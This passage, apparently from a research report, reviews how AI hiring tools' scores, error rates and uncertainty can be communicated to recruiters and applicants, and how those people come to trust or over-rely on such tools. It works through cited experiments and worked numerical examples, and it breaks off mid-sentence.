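The AI's explanations made students both more likely to accept right answers and more likely to correct wrong ones. Employers would want both effects, but the students still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, and both the question and the explanation are in words. But the explanations for the two tasks also came from different language models, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference was due to the task.

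Screening CVs partly resembles both tasks. A recruiter can use a CV to check the claim that an applicant has managed ten people, but not that the applicant will do well under pressure. If the LSAT result carries over to hiring, explanations should help most when they match each requirement to a line of the CV and point out any requirement without one. The bar charts are a reason for caution, because they covered every criterion and still made no detectable difference to accuracy. However, they gave percentages and didn't direct participants to the evidence.

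### Assessing applicants before seeing the ranking

Another remedy is to hide the tool's output until the recruiter has formed an opinion, so that the score can't anchor their judgement. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested this with 122 people, 71% of them students. In each of five rounds, participants chose one of six applicants for a sales manager job. They could listen to each applicant's recorded introduction, which lasted about a minute. One group first saw a ranking that sorted the applicants into two As, two Bs and two Cs. Another saw the ranking only after making a provisional choice, which they could then change. A third group never saw it.

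People who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions. Their average rating was 5.99 out of 7, compared with 5.76 for those who saw it first and 5.72 for those who never saw it. Their confidence in their ability to do the task also rose more over the five rounds.

They did not choose significantly better, and by the last two rounds nearly everyone in all three groups picked an A applicant. The ranking was always right, so the experiment can't show whether this order of work protects people from wrong advice. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently to a less reliable system. The ranking agreed with participants' provisional choices in 84% of cases, which may be why they were satisfied. A recruiter might be just as satisfied with a tool that agreed with a bad choice.

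The stronger argument for assessing applicants first is that it gives the employer two separate opinions to compare. Suppose a tool judges 80 of 100 applicants correctly, a recruiter who hasn't seen its advice judges 72 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 63 applicants and be right about 91% of those. They will disagree on the other 37, which include 14 of the tool's 20 mistakes.

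A second recruiter, just as accurate as the first, could then assess those 37 applicants without seeing either verdict and cast the deciding vote. Overall accuracy would rise to about 84%, higher than that of the tool or either recruiter alone. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an impressive but misleading CV can fool both the recruiters and the tool.

This procedure also requires a recruiter to read every file, which is impractical when thousands of people apply. An employer could use it for the final shortlist or for a random sample of the applicants the tool would reject. The tool can still influence people who form an opinion first, as the experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang showed.

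### Practising on the tool's mistakes

People may take errors more seriously after experiencing them than after only reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments by Manzey, Bahner and colleagues in which people controlled a simulated process with the help of an automated system. Those who saw the system fail during training later checked it more and relied on it less.

These experiments weren't about hiring, and relying less on a system doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions. A recruiter who saw only wrong recommendations in training might start to reject good ones too. Training should therefore include both right and wrong recommendations, with feedback after each decision on whether the recruiter was correct.

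Kupfer and colleagues also suggest deliberately putting errors into the tool during normal work and pointing them out when people miss them, but they didn't test this either. In hiring, an employer could add fictitious applicants, some of whom the tool has clearly misjudged. Because the employer knows the right answer for these applicants, it could measure over-reliance directly, which is rarely possible with real ones. In Dell'Acqua's model of the inattentive recruiter, checking isn't worth the effort when the tool is almost always right. The chance of being caught missing an error would give recruiters more reason to check.

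Some planted cases should come with correct recommendations. Otherwise, recruiters could score perfectly by overriding the tool whenever they suspected a file was planted. If the employer plants many more errors than the tool normally makes, recruiters may conclude that the tool is worse than it is. Results for any one recruiter will be imprecise. If a recruiter accepts 10 of 20 planted errors, their long-run acceptance rate for such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The employer would learn more by combining a whole team's results, and could then see whether a new warning or explanation had reduced over-reliance.

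### Changing how confident recruiters feel

Most of these remedies try to change how people see the tool, but people's confidence in their own judgement also affects whether they follow it. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) studied this with share prices rather than job applicants. In the experiment, 121 people read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's prediction when it differed from theirs.

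| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant was more confident | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Participant was less confident | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that "self-confidence shaping" (deliberately raising or lowering people's confidence) could improve the performance of people and AI together by nearly 50%. That figure comes from comparing the percentages in the table and is not an improvement in accuracy. People switched to right predictions 48% more often when they were less confident (41.2% compared with 27.9%), and to wrong ones 52% less often when they were more confident (20.9% compared with 43.2%). The calculation assumes perfect control over people's confidence, and the experiment didn't test whether changing it would improve their decisions.

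Making recruiters less confident in their own judgement would lead them to accept more of the tool's advice, both good and bad. To get them to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice, an employer would have to lower their confidence when the tool was right and raise it when the tool was wrong. But an employer who knew which recommendations were wrong could correct them directly.

Takayanagi and colleagues' suggestion to reword texts to influence confidence is also a poor fit for hiring. They suggest this because participants were more confident after reading a summary with positive or negative wording than after a neutral one. In hiring, the text would describe an applicant, so making it more positive or negative could change the recruiter's opinion of that person as well as the recruiter's confidence.

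Takayanagi and colleagues distinguish shaping from calibration, which aims to match people's confidence to their performance. Calibration seems better suited to recruitment. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, managers became more willing to use a good algorithm after learning how many of their own choices had been right. An employer that used planted cases could give recruiters similar feedback by showing them their own results next to the tool's for each kind of job. A recruiter might then learn, for example, to trust the tool's ratings of accountants but check its ratings of nurses.

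## How should scores, error rates and uncertainty be shown to recruiters?

Two tools with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes, and the same tool can be much more useful for some vacancies than for others. A single accuracy percentage, like the one Dell'Acqua's recruiters read, shows neither difference, but it is the figure employers usually give recruiters when they report how well a tool performs.

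### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. A tool correctly classifies 85% of the suitable applicants and 85% of the unsuitable ones.

| | Tool recommends | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suitable** | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| **Unsuitable** | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| **Total** | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The tool is 85% accurate, but only 85 of the 220 applicants it recommends (39%) are suitable. A recruiter who thinks "85% accurate" means that 85% of the recommended applicants are suitable will expect 187 suitable applicants.

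The gap arises because unsuitable applicants outnumber suitable ones by nine to one, so even a small error rate among them means that many are recommended. If 500 of the 1,000 applicants were suitable, the same tool would recommend 425 suitable applicants and 75 unsuitable ones, and 85% of its recommendations would be right. If only 20 were suitable, it would recommend 17 suitable applicants and 147 unsuitable ones, and about 10% would be right. A vendor that tests its tool on CVs from equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants can therefore report an accurate figure that leads most clients to expect far too much.

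Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. Another tool might recommend 30 of the suitable applicants and 80 of the unsuitable ones. It would be right about 850 people, so it would also be 85% accurate, but it would miss 70 suitable applicants instead of 15.

Even separate error rates can confuse people, because a percentage depends on the group it is calculated from. The 15 suitable people whom the first tool rejects make up 2% of its rejections but 15% of all suitable applicants. A vendor could truthfully describe either figure as the tool's error rate for rejections. Counts like those in the table show who the mistakes affect. To produce them for a real vacancy, an employer needs to know roughly how many applicants are suitable, which it can estimate by having recruiters fully assess a random sample.

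### How precise is a score?

A score also needs a margin of error, because the tool might give the same applicant a different number next time. Classical test theory gives the typical size of this error:

standard error of a score = SD × √(1 − consistency)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely applicants' scores are spread. If the SD is 10 points and the tool's consistency is 0.80, the standard error is 10 × √(1 − 0.80), or about 4.5 points. About 95% of scores should then fall within nine points of the applicant's stable score, the average the tool would give over many attempts.

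The gap between two applicants' scores includes the error in each score, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single score, or about 6.3 points. If one applicant scores 82 and another 77, the gap is smaller than its standard error and is weak grounds for ranking one above the other. Still, if scores and errors are normally distributed, there is about a 76% chance that the applicant with 82 also has the higher stable score. A recruiter with one interview slot and no other information should choose that applicant, but a relevant fact the tool has missed could easily outweigh five points.

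Few recruiters will know how to interpret a consistency of 0.80. Metsämuuronen and Niemensivu (2025), in *How to Make Sense of Reliability?*, note that the textbook explanation, in which 80% of the variation in scores is real and 20% is error, itself needs a lot of explaining. They also quote the view that 0.80 is far too low for many practical uses and that tests used for important decisions should aim for 0.95. Their own plain-language explanation describes how a test's individual questions relate to its total score, so it doesn't suit a tool that produces only one number.

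Recruiters would probably find it clearer to be told what happens when the tool scores everyone twice. A tool with a consistency of 0.80 would put two random applicants in the same order both times in about 80% of cases, and one with a consistency of 0.95 would do so in about 90%. If an employer used the first tool to choose the 220 highest scorers out of 1,000 for interview, a second run would replace about a third of them.

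### Ranks, bands and ties

An exact ranking hides this uncertainty. The applicant in 12th place looks better than the one in 13th even if only a tenth of a point separates them. Employers can instead group similar scores into bands and treat everyone in a band as equal.

Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg describe a form of banding that Cascio and colleagues proposed in 1991, partly because strict ranking often excludes members of protected groups. This method allows for the possibility that measurement error explains the gap between two scores. A typical band starts at the top score and extends down by 1.96 standard errors of the difference, the usual 95% threshold. The table shows the result for 400 applicants whose scores are normally distributed with an average of 60, an SD of 10 and a top score of 90.

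| Consistency | Standard error of a score | Standard error of a difference | Width of the band | Applicants in the top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 16 |
| 0.64 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 36 |

If a tool's consistency is below about 0.87, the band is wider than the standard deviation of the scores. Such bands are likely to include a large proportion of applicants, according to *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability*. This is inconvenient for an employer who wants a shortlist of five, but a narrower band would only conceal how poorly the tool distinguishes between applicants.

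Banding also has drawbacks. It discards the modest information in small score gaps, such as the 76% chance in the example above. It also still separates applicants who differ very little, when one scores just above the edge of a band and the other just below it. Showing pairs of applicants as tied doesn't solve this problem. At a consistency of 0.80, an applicant who scores 90 ties with one who scores 80, who in turn ties with one who scores 70, but 90 and 70 are too far apart to tie.

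People disagree most strongly about how to choose between candidates in the same score band. *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) presents the views of proponents, critics and neutral observers on a form of banding in which employers consider criteria likely to increase diversity.

The formula for the error is also disputed. Gasperson, in *Corrections to Twenty Years of Banding*, cites a 1979 argument that the usual calculation is wrong, and adds that researchers often overlook the tendency of scores to move towards the average when people retake a test. A high score is usually partly luck. If the average is 60 and the test's consistency is 0.80, the best estimate of the stable score of someone who got 82 is 77.6, with a standard error of 4.0 rather than 4.5. The usual error band, centred on 82, is therefore slightly too high and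 slightly too wide.

US federal agencies have tried both narrow rankings and broad groups. Under the "rule of three", hiring managers chose from the three highest-ranked candidates. According to Nextgov's *OPM implements years-in-the-making update to federal hiring process* (2025), managers often rejected all three and advertised the job again. Category rating, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) introduced in 2004, sorted qualified applicants into groups such as good, better and best. This gave managers more choice, but they found it hard to tell apart people in the same group.

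OPM's final rule, *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (September 2025), established a "rule of many", under which agencies rank applicants by score but let managers choose from a wider range at the top. Interior Business Center's *Rule of Many* describes this as the preferred method and requires a written justification from managers who want to use another. The method gives managers more room to use their own knowledge of the job, but a numerical ranking can still lead them to treat a one-point gap as meaningful.

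An employer using an AI selection tool could show recruiters each score with its margin of error and list the applicants in the top band in random order. Recruiters could then consult the exact scores when they had no better reason to choose between applicants.

### When is a score a probability?

Many tools express scores as percentages, which recruiters may take for probabilities. A score deserves that interpretation only if it is calibrated, so that about 70% of the applicants who get 70% turn out to be suitable. To check this, a tester sorts past applicants into groups by their stated probability and counts how many in each group were suitable. For an imaginary tool, the results might look like this:

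| Stated probability | Applicants | Suitable | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| 30% | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| 50% | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| 70% | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The tool's low probabilities are about right. The shortfall in the 70% group could be due to chance, because with 50 applicants the true share could plausibly be from 50% to 76%. But the tool is clearly overconfident about applicants it gives a 90% probability.

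Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a tool that gave everyone a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose. A tool could also rank every applicant correctly and still give percentages that were far too high. Calibration can also fail when the tool moves to a new job or a different group of applicants, so a tool that is well calibrated for graduates may not be for experienced managers.

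A "92% match" might mean that the software found 11 of the 12 skills in the advert, or that the CV's wording closely resembles that of the job description. Such scores are often not probabilities. When Manatal gave the technologist's CV 28% in the tests described earlier, nothing suggested that 28% of people with that score would succeed in the job. To convert match scores into probabilities, a vendor would need to know how applicants with each score had performed in the job. If it used recruiters' verdicts instead, "70%" would mean a 70% chance that a recruiter would approve of the applicant. Vendors that haven't done this conversion should show their scores without a percent sign.

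Even specialists can infer the wrong probability from a correct chart. *Lost in Translation* (Litano, Collmus and Zhang, 2018) includes an example from A.J. Thurston, who developed a system to screen out trainees likely to fail a final test, which took more than 45 points to pass. Thurston divided the trainees into fifths by predicted score and plotted each fifth's average result. For the lowest fifth, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 40 to 44, and he wrongly concluded that anyone in that group had a 95% chance of failing.

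If the interval describes the group's average, as the chart suggests, that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the trainees' results averaged 42 with an SD of 6. About 31% of them would pass, even though the employer could be very sure the average was below 45.

### Describing validity to managers

The people who buy selection tools need to understand validity, which psychologists usually report as a correlation. Litano and colleagues recount an HR director's complaint that most selection methods predict "only about 50%". The director had misread a correlation of 0.50 as a percentage. Squaring the correlation shows that the scores account for 25% of the variation in job performance, but that figure sounds even less impressive and doesn't tell an employer how many good hires to expect. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* calls squaring correlations misleading and recommends comparing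 them with familiar effects or describing their concrete consequences.

Several formats are meant to make the consequences clearer. The table describes a tool whose scores correlate at 0.30 with job performance, assuming both are normally distributed.

| Format | What a manager would read |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The correlation is 0.30 |
| Squared correlation | Scores account for 9% of the variation in performance |
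| Binomial effect size display | 65% of people with above-average scores become above-average performers, compared with 35% of the rest |
| Common-language effect size | Of two random people, the one with the higher score performs better about 60% of the time |
| Expectancy chart | From the lowest fifth of scores to the highest, 33%, 43%, 50%, 57% and 67% become above-average performers |

The binomial effect size display is easy to read but wrong in this case. It adds half the correlation to 50% for the higher-scoring group and subtracts it for the lower-scoring group. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the real percentages would be about 60% and 40%. Zhang (2018), in *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics*, warns that percentages derived from a correlation may not match the data, and offers a free calculator that uses actual records. Those records can also reveal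 a nonlinear relationship, such as very high scorers performing no better than fairly high scorers.

An expectancy chart can make the same data look far more impressive than a scatter plot. In an example from Litano and colleagues, scores on the ACT, a US college admissions test, had a correlation of about 0.30 with students' grades. The scatter plot looks like a shapeless cloud. In the expectancy chart, about 70% of students in the top fifth of ACT scores had a grade average above 3.5, compared with less than 25% in the bottom fifth.

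#### What experiments have found

Brooks, Dalal and Nolan (2014), in *Are Common Language Effect Sizes Easier to Understand Than Traditional Effect Sizes?*, ran the first experiments on whether such formats help. People found the formats easier to understand than correlations and squared correlations. They also rated training programmes as more effective, and were willing to pay more for them, when they read about the benefits in one of the newer formats.

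Zhang found a similar pattern with 172 US adults who read about the ACT. Those who saw an expectancy chart, a binomial display or a common-language statement rated their own understanding of the evidence 0.89 standard deviations higher than those who saw a correlation or its square. They also rated the ACT 0.61 standard deviations higher on usefulness for admissions.

*Communicating Validity Information to Differentially Experienced Audiences* (Voss and Lake, 2020) tested eight formats for showing that structured interviews predict job performance much better than unstructured ones (correlations of 0.57 and 0.20). Structured interviews use set questions and a scoring method. The participants were 246 students, 245 working adults who had never interviewed anyone, and 144 people with hiring experience. Each person saw only one format.

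| Format | Understanding, everyone | Understanding, hiring managers | Usefulness of structured interviews, hiring managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.06 |
| Squared correlation | 3.67 | 3.96 | 3.83 |
| Common-language effect size | 4.28 | 4.70 | 4.16 |
| Binomial effect size display | 4.26 | 4.71 | 4.06 |
| Risk ratio | 4.37 | 4.50 | 3.72 |
| Odds ratio | 4.34 | 4.39 | 4.10 |
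| Natural frequencies (counts of people) | 4.09 | 4.56 | 3.98 |
| Taylor-Russell table (expected share of successful hires) | 4.43 | 4.39 | 4.05 |

Voss and Lake conclude that the six newer formats work better than the two traditional ones, but much of that advantage comes from how badly the squared correlation did. Across all participants, the plain correlation did not differ detectably from any of the newer formats.

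The format made no detectable difference to how useful the hiring managers thought structured interviews were. Voss and Lake suggest that managers may trust their own experience more than statistics, or may accept the evidence but find structured interviews impractical. Some may worry that a standard procedure would deny them credit for good decisions. With only about 18 managers per format, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

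Participants rated their understanding of counts of people no higher than their understanding of correlations. This seems to be only weak evidence against showing error rates as counts, because participants never had to use the figures. Someone who confidently misreads a correlation of 0.50 as "50%" would also rate their understanding highly.

A doctoral dissertation, *Using Icon Array as a Visual Aid for Communicating Validity Information*, objectively tested people's understanding of data. An icon array is a grid of small symbols, with some coloured to show how many people out of a total have a given outcome. People answered questions about the data better with an icon array than with a bar graph. The icon array was equally useful to people who were good and bad at reading graphs, whereas bar graphs and binomial displays were more useful to those who were good at it. For the tool in the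 opening example, an icon array could show 220 recommended applicants with 85 of them in colour.

#### Understanding is not the same as being persuaded

Many of these researchers want employers to use better selection methods, so they count a more favourable opinion of a method as a success. That makes sense for structured interviews, which have good evidence behind them, but a vendor could use the same formats to sell a mediocre tool.

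Comparisons with familiar effects carry the same risk. In an experiment reported in *Apples, oranges, and ironing boards* (Childers, Highhouse and Brooks, 2022), 350 lay people judged the validity of a test of sales ability. Those who first saw lower figures for medical treatments rated the test 0.68 standard deviations more favourably than those who saw only the test's figures. Absurd comparisons with low figures raised ratings just as much, so people may have responded to the contrast between the numbers rather than to anything the medical comparison taught them about the test's value.

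The effect also depends on the number of comparisons and their layout. *Frequency and Anchoring Effects on Lay Impressions of Comparison Validity Estimates* (2023), a follow-up dissertation, reports that showing more of the weaker comparisons unexpectedly made people less favourable to the main result, perhaps because there was too much to take in. People gave higher estimates of a hiring test's effectiveness when they saw the comparisons together rather than one after another.

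To test whether a display informs people, researchers would have to try it with both a good tool and a poor one. A clear display should improve opinions of the good tool and lower opinions of the poor one, while a merely persuasive display would improve opinions of both. The most relevant comparison for an employer is between the tool and the procedure it would replace for the same job.

### Showing the uncertainty in a ranking

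Managers consider a tool's validity mostly when they buy it, but recruiters work with its rankings every day. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a prototype that shows recruiters how uncertain a ranking is. The researchers, most of them at IBM, used job adverts and anonymised profiles from a widely used hiring platform. "Humble AI" is a design approach in which developers should acknowledge the limits of a system's knowledge, explore alternative decisions and consider values beyond performance.

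The method treats the scoring software as a black box. It repeatedly hides random parts of a candidate's profile and rescores what remains, which gives a range of possible scores instead of a single score. It then draws a score at random from each candidate's range, ranks everyone, and repeats this many times. The resulting "rank set" gives the probability that a candidate takes each place in the ranking.

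Two numbers summarise each rank set. The expected rank is the average place, weighted by probability. A candidate with a 50% chance of coming first, a 30% chance of coming second and a 20% chance of coming tenth has an expected rank of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.1. Entropy measures how spread out the possibilities are:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each rank, and the formula sums over all ranks. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 for a candidate who always comes third and 3.9 for one who is equally likely to take any of 50 places. The average entropy for the jobs in the study ranged from 2.7 to 3.7, about as uncertain as an equal chance of taking any of 14 to 41 places.

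Recruiters first see an ordinary ranked list. They can switch on a "humble" view, which sorts candidates by expected rank and adds a second table of candidates whose ranking is highly uncertain (high entropy) and whose files may deserve a closer look. Recruiters can also change how many of these candidates they see.

For each of 16 job adverts, Nair and colleagues compared the top 50 of 1,000 candidates in the ordinary ranking with the top 50 by expected rank. Their similarity scores imply that the two lists typically shared about 13 people. The lists shared 41 people for a pharmaceutical warehouse job, one for a sales executive job and none for a business development manager job. Two random lists of 50 would share two or three.

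Nair and colleagues take this as evidence that the ordinary rankings can be arbitrary, but the method can't fully establish that, because hiding parts of a profile removes relevant information as well as noise. A nurse whose licence is hidden should fall in the ranking, so a large change may mean that the software responded to important information. The amount of uncertainty also depends on how much of each profile the method hides.

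Nair and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true ranking and added random noise to the scores. Expected ranks came closer to the true ranking than single scores did. Averaging generally reduces random error, but it wouldn't correct a systematic error, such as a low score for every unfamiliar university. They acknowledge that they can't check their uncertainty estimates against real outcomes, because nobody knows the true result of a screening decision.

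They also presented the prototype at a half-day workshop with 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policymakers. Participants liked the general idea but said recruiters would probably need training and had little time for detailed reviews. One pointed out that a separate table of uncertain candidates could make those candidates look doubtful, even though the uncertainty comes from the software. The researchers may therefore combine the two tables. They haven't yet tested whether the display changes whom recruiters choose or improves their choices.

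### Showing confidence in each recommendation

A confidence rating for each applicant could help recruiters tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. The rating has to come from the tool's track record or internal probabilities, because a language model's confident wording is a poor guide to whether it is right. The rating also has to separate easy cases from hard ones.

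Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 applicants. It labels 70 of its recommendations confident, of which 63 are right, and 30 unsure, of which 17 are right. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time follows the confident recommendations and judges the other 30 applicants without the tool. This gives about 85 correct decisions. If the tool were right 80% of the time in both groups, the same procedure would give only about 78, fewer than the tool alone. The gain would also shrink if the recruiter were less accurate on the applicants labelled unsure.

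*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested whether people benefit from seeing an AI's probabilities, using visual puzzles rather than hiring decisions. Four groups of 20 people received answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time, and one group also saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer. That group got 60.5% of the puzzles right, the most of any group, but accuracy did not differ detectably between the four. It also corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. The differences between groups in correcting mistakes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and the probabilities and the explanations came from different AI models.

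People who saw the probabilities rated them clearer than a separate group rated the explanations. But the probabilities didn't help on the law-school admission questions described earlier.

| Law-school questions | AI's answer only | Answer with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% |

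With 20 people in each group, these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, the probabilities made people warier of all the AI's answers rather than better at spotting the wrong ones.

Letting software act on the probabilities may work better than asking people to interpret them. For the visual puzzles, the researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any of the groups, if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top option was much more probable than the second, and the participant's answer had been used otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the answers of people who had seen the probabilities, so the rule still needs testing on new participants.

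Similarly, an employer could use a tool's confidence to decide which applications get a full reading. The employer should still check a random sample of the high-confidence recommendations, because a tool can be wrong about everyone with an unfamiliar qualification even when its confidence is high.

### A specimen reliability statement

The sample below combines findings from the research above. It is not an official form, and nobody has tested it on recruiters. The tool and all the figures are invented, and the results match those in the opening example.

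| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing which applicants for customer service jobs to interview. Not for final hiring decisions or other jobs. |
| Population | 1,000 external applicants to UK branches, January to March 2026. |
| Outcome | Suitable for interview, according to experienced recruiters. The test did not measure job performance. |
| Tester | Two recruiters independent of the vendor, who read every application without seeing its score. A third settled disagreements. |
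| Date and version | June 2026, version 4.2. Test again by June 2027, or sooner if the model, scoring method or job changes. |
| Suitable applicants missed | 15 of 100 (plausible range: 9 to 23). |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 135 of 900 (plausible range: 115 to 157). |
| Meaning of a recommendation | About 4 in 10 recommended applicants were suitable. |
| Meaning of a score | A measure of fit from 0 to 100, not a probability of success. |
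| Consistency | 0.80. A second run replaced 75 of the 220 recommended applicants. A gap of less than 12 points may be due to chance. |
| Comparison with the existing procedure | A recruiter who screened the same applications in the usual way and also chose 220 found 70 of the 100 suitable applicants. The tool found 85. |
| Selection rates | 23% of women and 21% of men. Too few applicants over 60 for a useful comparison. |
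| Known failures | Overlooks some foreign qualifications, misreads CVs with two columns, and favours CVs that repeat the advert's wording. |

The outcome is the item readers are most likely to misunderstand, because recruiters' judgements are not a record of job performance. An employer that later collects performance data should report those results separately from the ones based on recruiters' judgements.

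Few recruiters will open a full statement while working through 400 applications. The dashboard could therefore show two lines from it: about four in ten recommended applicants are suitable, and the tool misses about 15 in every 100 suitable applicants. The employer should recalculate the first figure for each kind of job, because it depends on the proportion of applicants who are suitable.

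## What makes applicants trust an AI selection tool?

Applicants see even less of a selection tool than recruiters do. A recruiter who uses one for months sees hundreds of scores and can compare some with the CVs. An applicant sees one result at most and usually can't tell whether it was right, because a rejection looks the same whether the tool misread the CV or 30 better people applied. The applicant also loses far more than the recruiter when the tool makes a mistake.

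Recruiters who distrust a tool can overrule it, but applicants can only withdraw, try to game it or complain. Someone who withdraws may give up a job they would have got, and someone who fills a CV with phrases from the advert makes the scores less informative about everybody. Complaints rarely succeed when the applicant doesn't know what the tool did. Employers have a reason to seek applicants' trust because they don't want to lose good ones. The easiest way is to offer reassurance that reveals little about how well the tool works.

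### Calling a tool "approved"

Schick and Fischer (2021), in *Dear Computer on My Desk, Which Candidate Fits Best?*, tested one of the simplest reassurances, a label describing the AI system as "tried and true" or "approved" rather than "new". They asked 96 students in Germany to imagine applying for their dream job. Each student read five short scenarios, drawn at random from a set of 27, in which AI carried out the first stage of selection. The scenarios varied the label, the selection method (an algorithm, speech analysis or an interview with a robot) and what it assessed (skills, personality or likely job performance). Every scenario ended in rejection. The students then rated how extensively the process had evaluated their knowledge, their motivation, and their strengths and weaknesses.

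The description made no detectable difference to any of the three ratings (p = 0.66, 0.49 and 0.19). The method mattered more, as students thought the algorithm evaluated their knowledge more thoroughly than speech analysis did (by 0.43 points on a four-point scale) or the robot did (by 0.21 points). For motivation, the description seemed to matter in certain combinations with the other two features, but the same test across all three ratings was not significant (p = 0.08).

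Schick and Fischer nevertheless advise employers who use complex methods to offer signs of high reliability, such as expert opinions. Those might work better than a one-word label, but the experiment didn't test them. It also measured how thorough the assessment seemed, and people can find a test thorough and still distrust it. The scenarios didn't explain who had approved the system or for what purpose, so the students had good reason to ignore the label.

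### Comparing the tool with human recruiters

More specific information can change people's opinions of a selection algorithm. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,382 people in total. Some participants learned that an algorithm led to more women or racial minorities being hired than human recruiters did. They thought it more able, benevolent and honest, and were more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. When the algorithm led to fewer women or minorities being hired, all these effects reversed.

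The effect on perceived ability is surprising, because participants had learned only who got hired, not how well those people worked. They may have reasoned that biased recruiters overlook good candidates, so a fairer algorithm must be a better judge. But an algorithm can be fairer without being better at judging candidates. Suppose half the applicants for a job are women and recruiters give them 30% of the places. A tool that chose at random would give women about 50%, but it would be useless for finding good workers.

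Still, applicants learn more from a comparison like this than from the word "approved", because the result could have been unfavourable to the tool. At Jobindex, for example, the software's top-ranked candidates would have included fewer women than the recruiters chose. But an employer could mislead applicants by publishing only favourable comparisons, or by combining results from jobs where the tool helps women and jobs where it doesn't.

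Employers also decide whether to adopt an algorithm and whether to follow its recommendations. Their willingness to do either is different from an applicant's willingness to have the algorithm judge their application.

### Learning that AI is involved

People tend to think less of a selection process when they learn that AI will judge them. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, found in four online studies that people considered hiring by an algorithm alone less fair than hiring that involved a person. Those who had been successful felt the same way, so resentment at being rejected doesn't fully explain the result. One likely reason is that people expect an algorithm to miss what makes them different from other candidates.

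Applicants who find a hiring process unfair may think less of the employer and be less inclined to apply again, as Malin (2025) notes. They may also be less willing to accept a job if they learn that an algorithm rather than a recruiter analysed their interview.

Opinions of algorithms aren't uniformly negative. *Algorithms in personnel selection* (Koch-Bayram, 2023) reports that, in experiments, algorithms break most of the rules people use to judge whether a procedure is fair, but satisfy the rule of consistency. Some tools break that rule too, because they give the same CV different scores.

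#### Accuracy or a say in the decision?

Applicants might dislike AI decisions because they expect more mistakes, or because they want a person to consider them however accurate the software is. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tried to separate these motives by showing 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asking which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

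| Change | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
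| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Human involvement was therefore worth about as much to these job seekers as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

The value participants placed on a human review barely changed with the system's error rate, and the data rule out a change of more than about three percentage points. If people valued review only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more of them. For example, a review that rescues half of the qualified applicants who were wrongly rejected would save 15 in every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 30% of them, but only five if it wrongly rejected 10%.

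One interpretation is that applicants see a right of appeal as a sign of respect. But they may also have doubted that an appeal would work at an employer with such a poor tool. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The choices were hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort. Participants also had to pick one of the two systems, even if they would have accepted neither.

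### Choosing between a human and an AI interviewer

In Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment with real applicants, introduced earlier for its effects on hiring, PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent identified itself as AI at the start of the call and told applicants that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

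Most of the detail on applicants' reactions comes from the August 2025 version of the paper. Among those who made a choice, Jabarian and Henkel found that 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among people who had applied online and 69% among those who had walked into a recruitment office. The other two groups, which had no choice, compare as follows:

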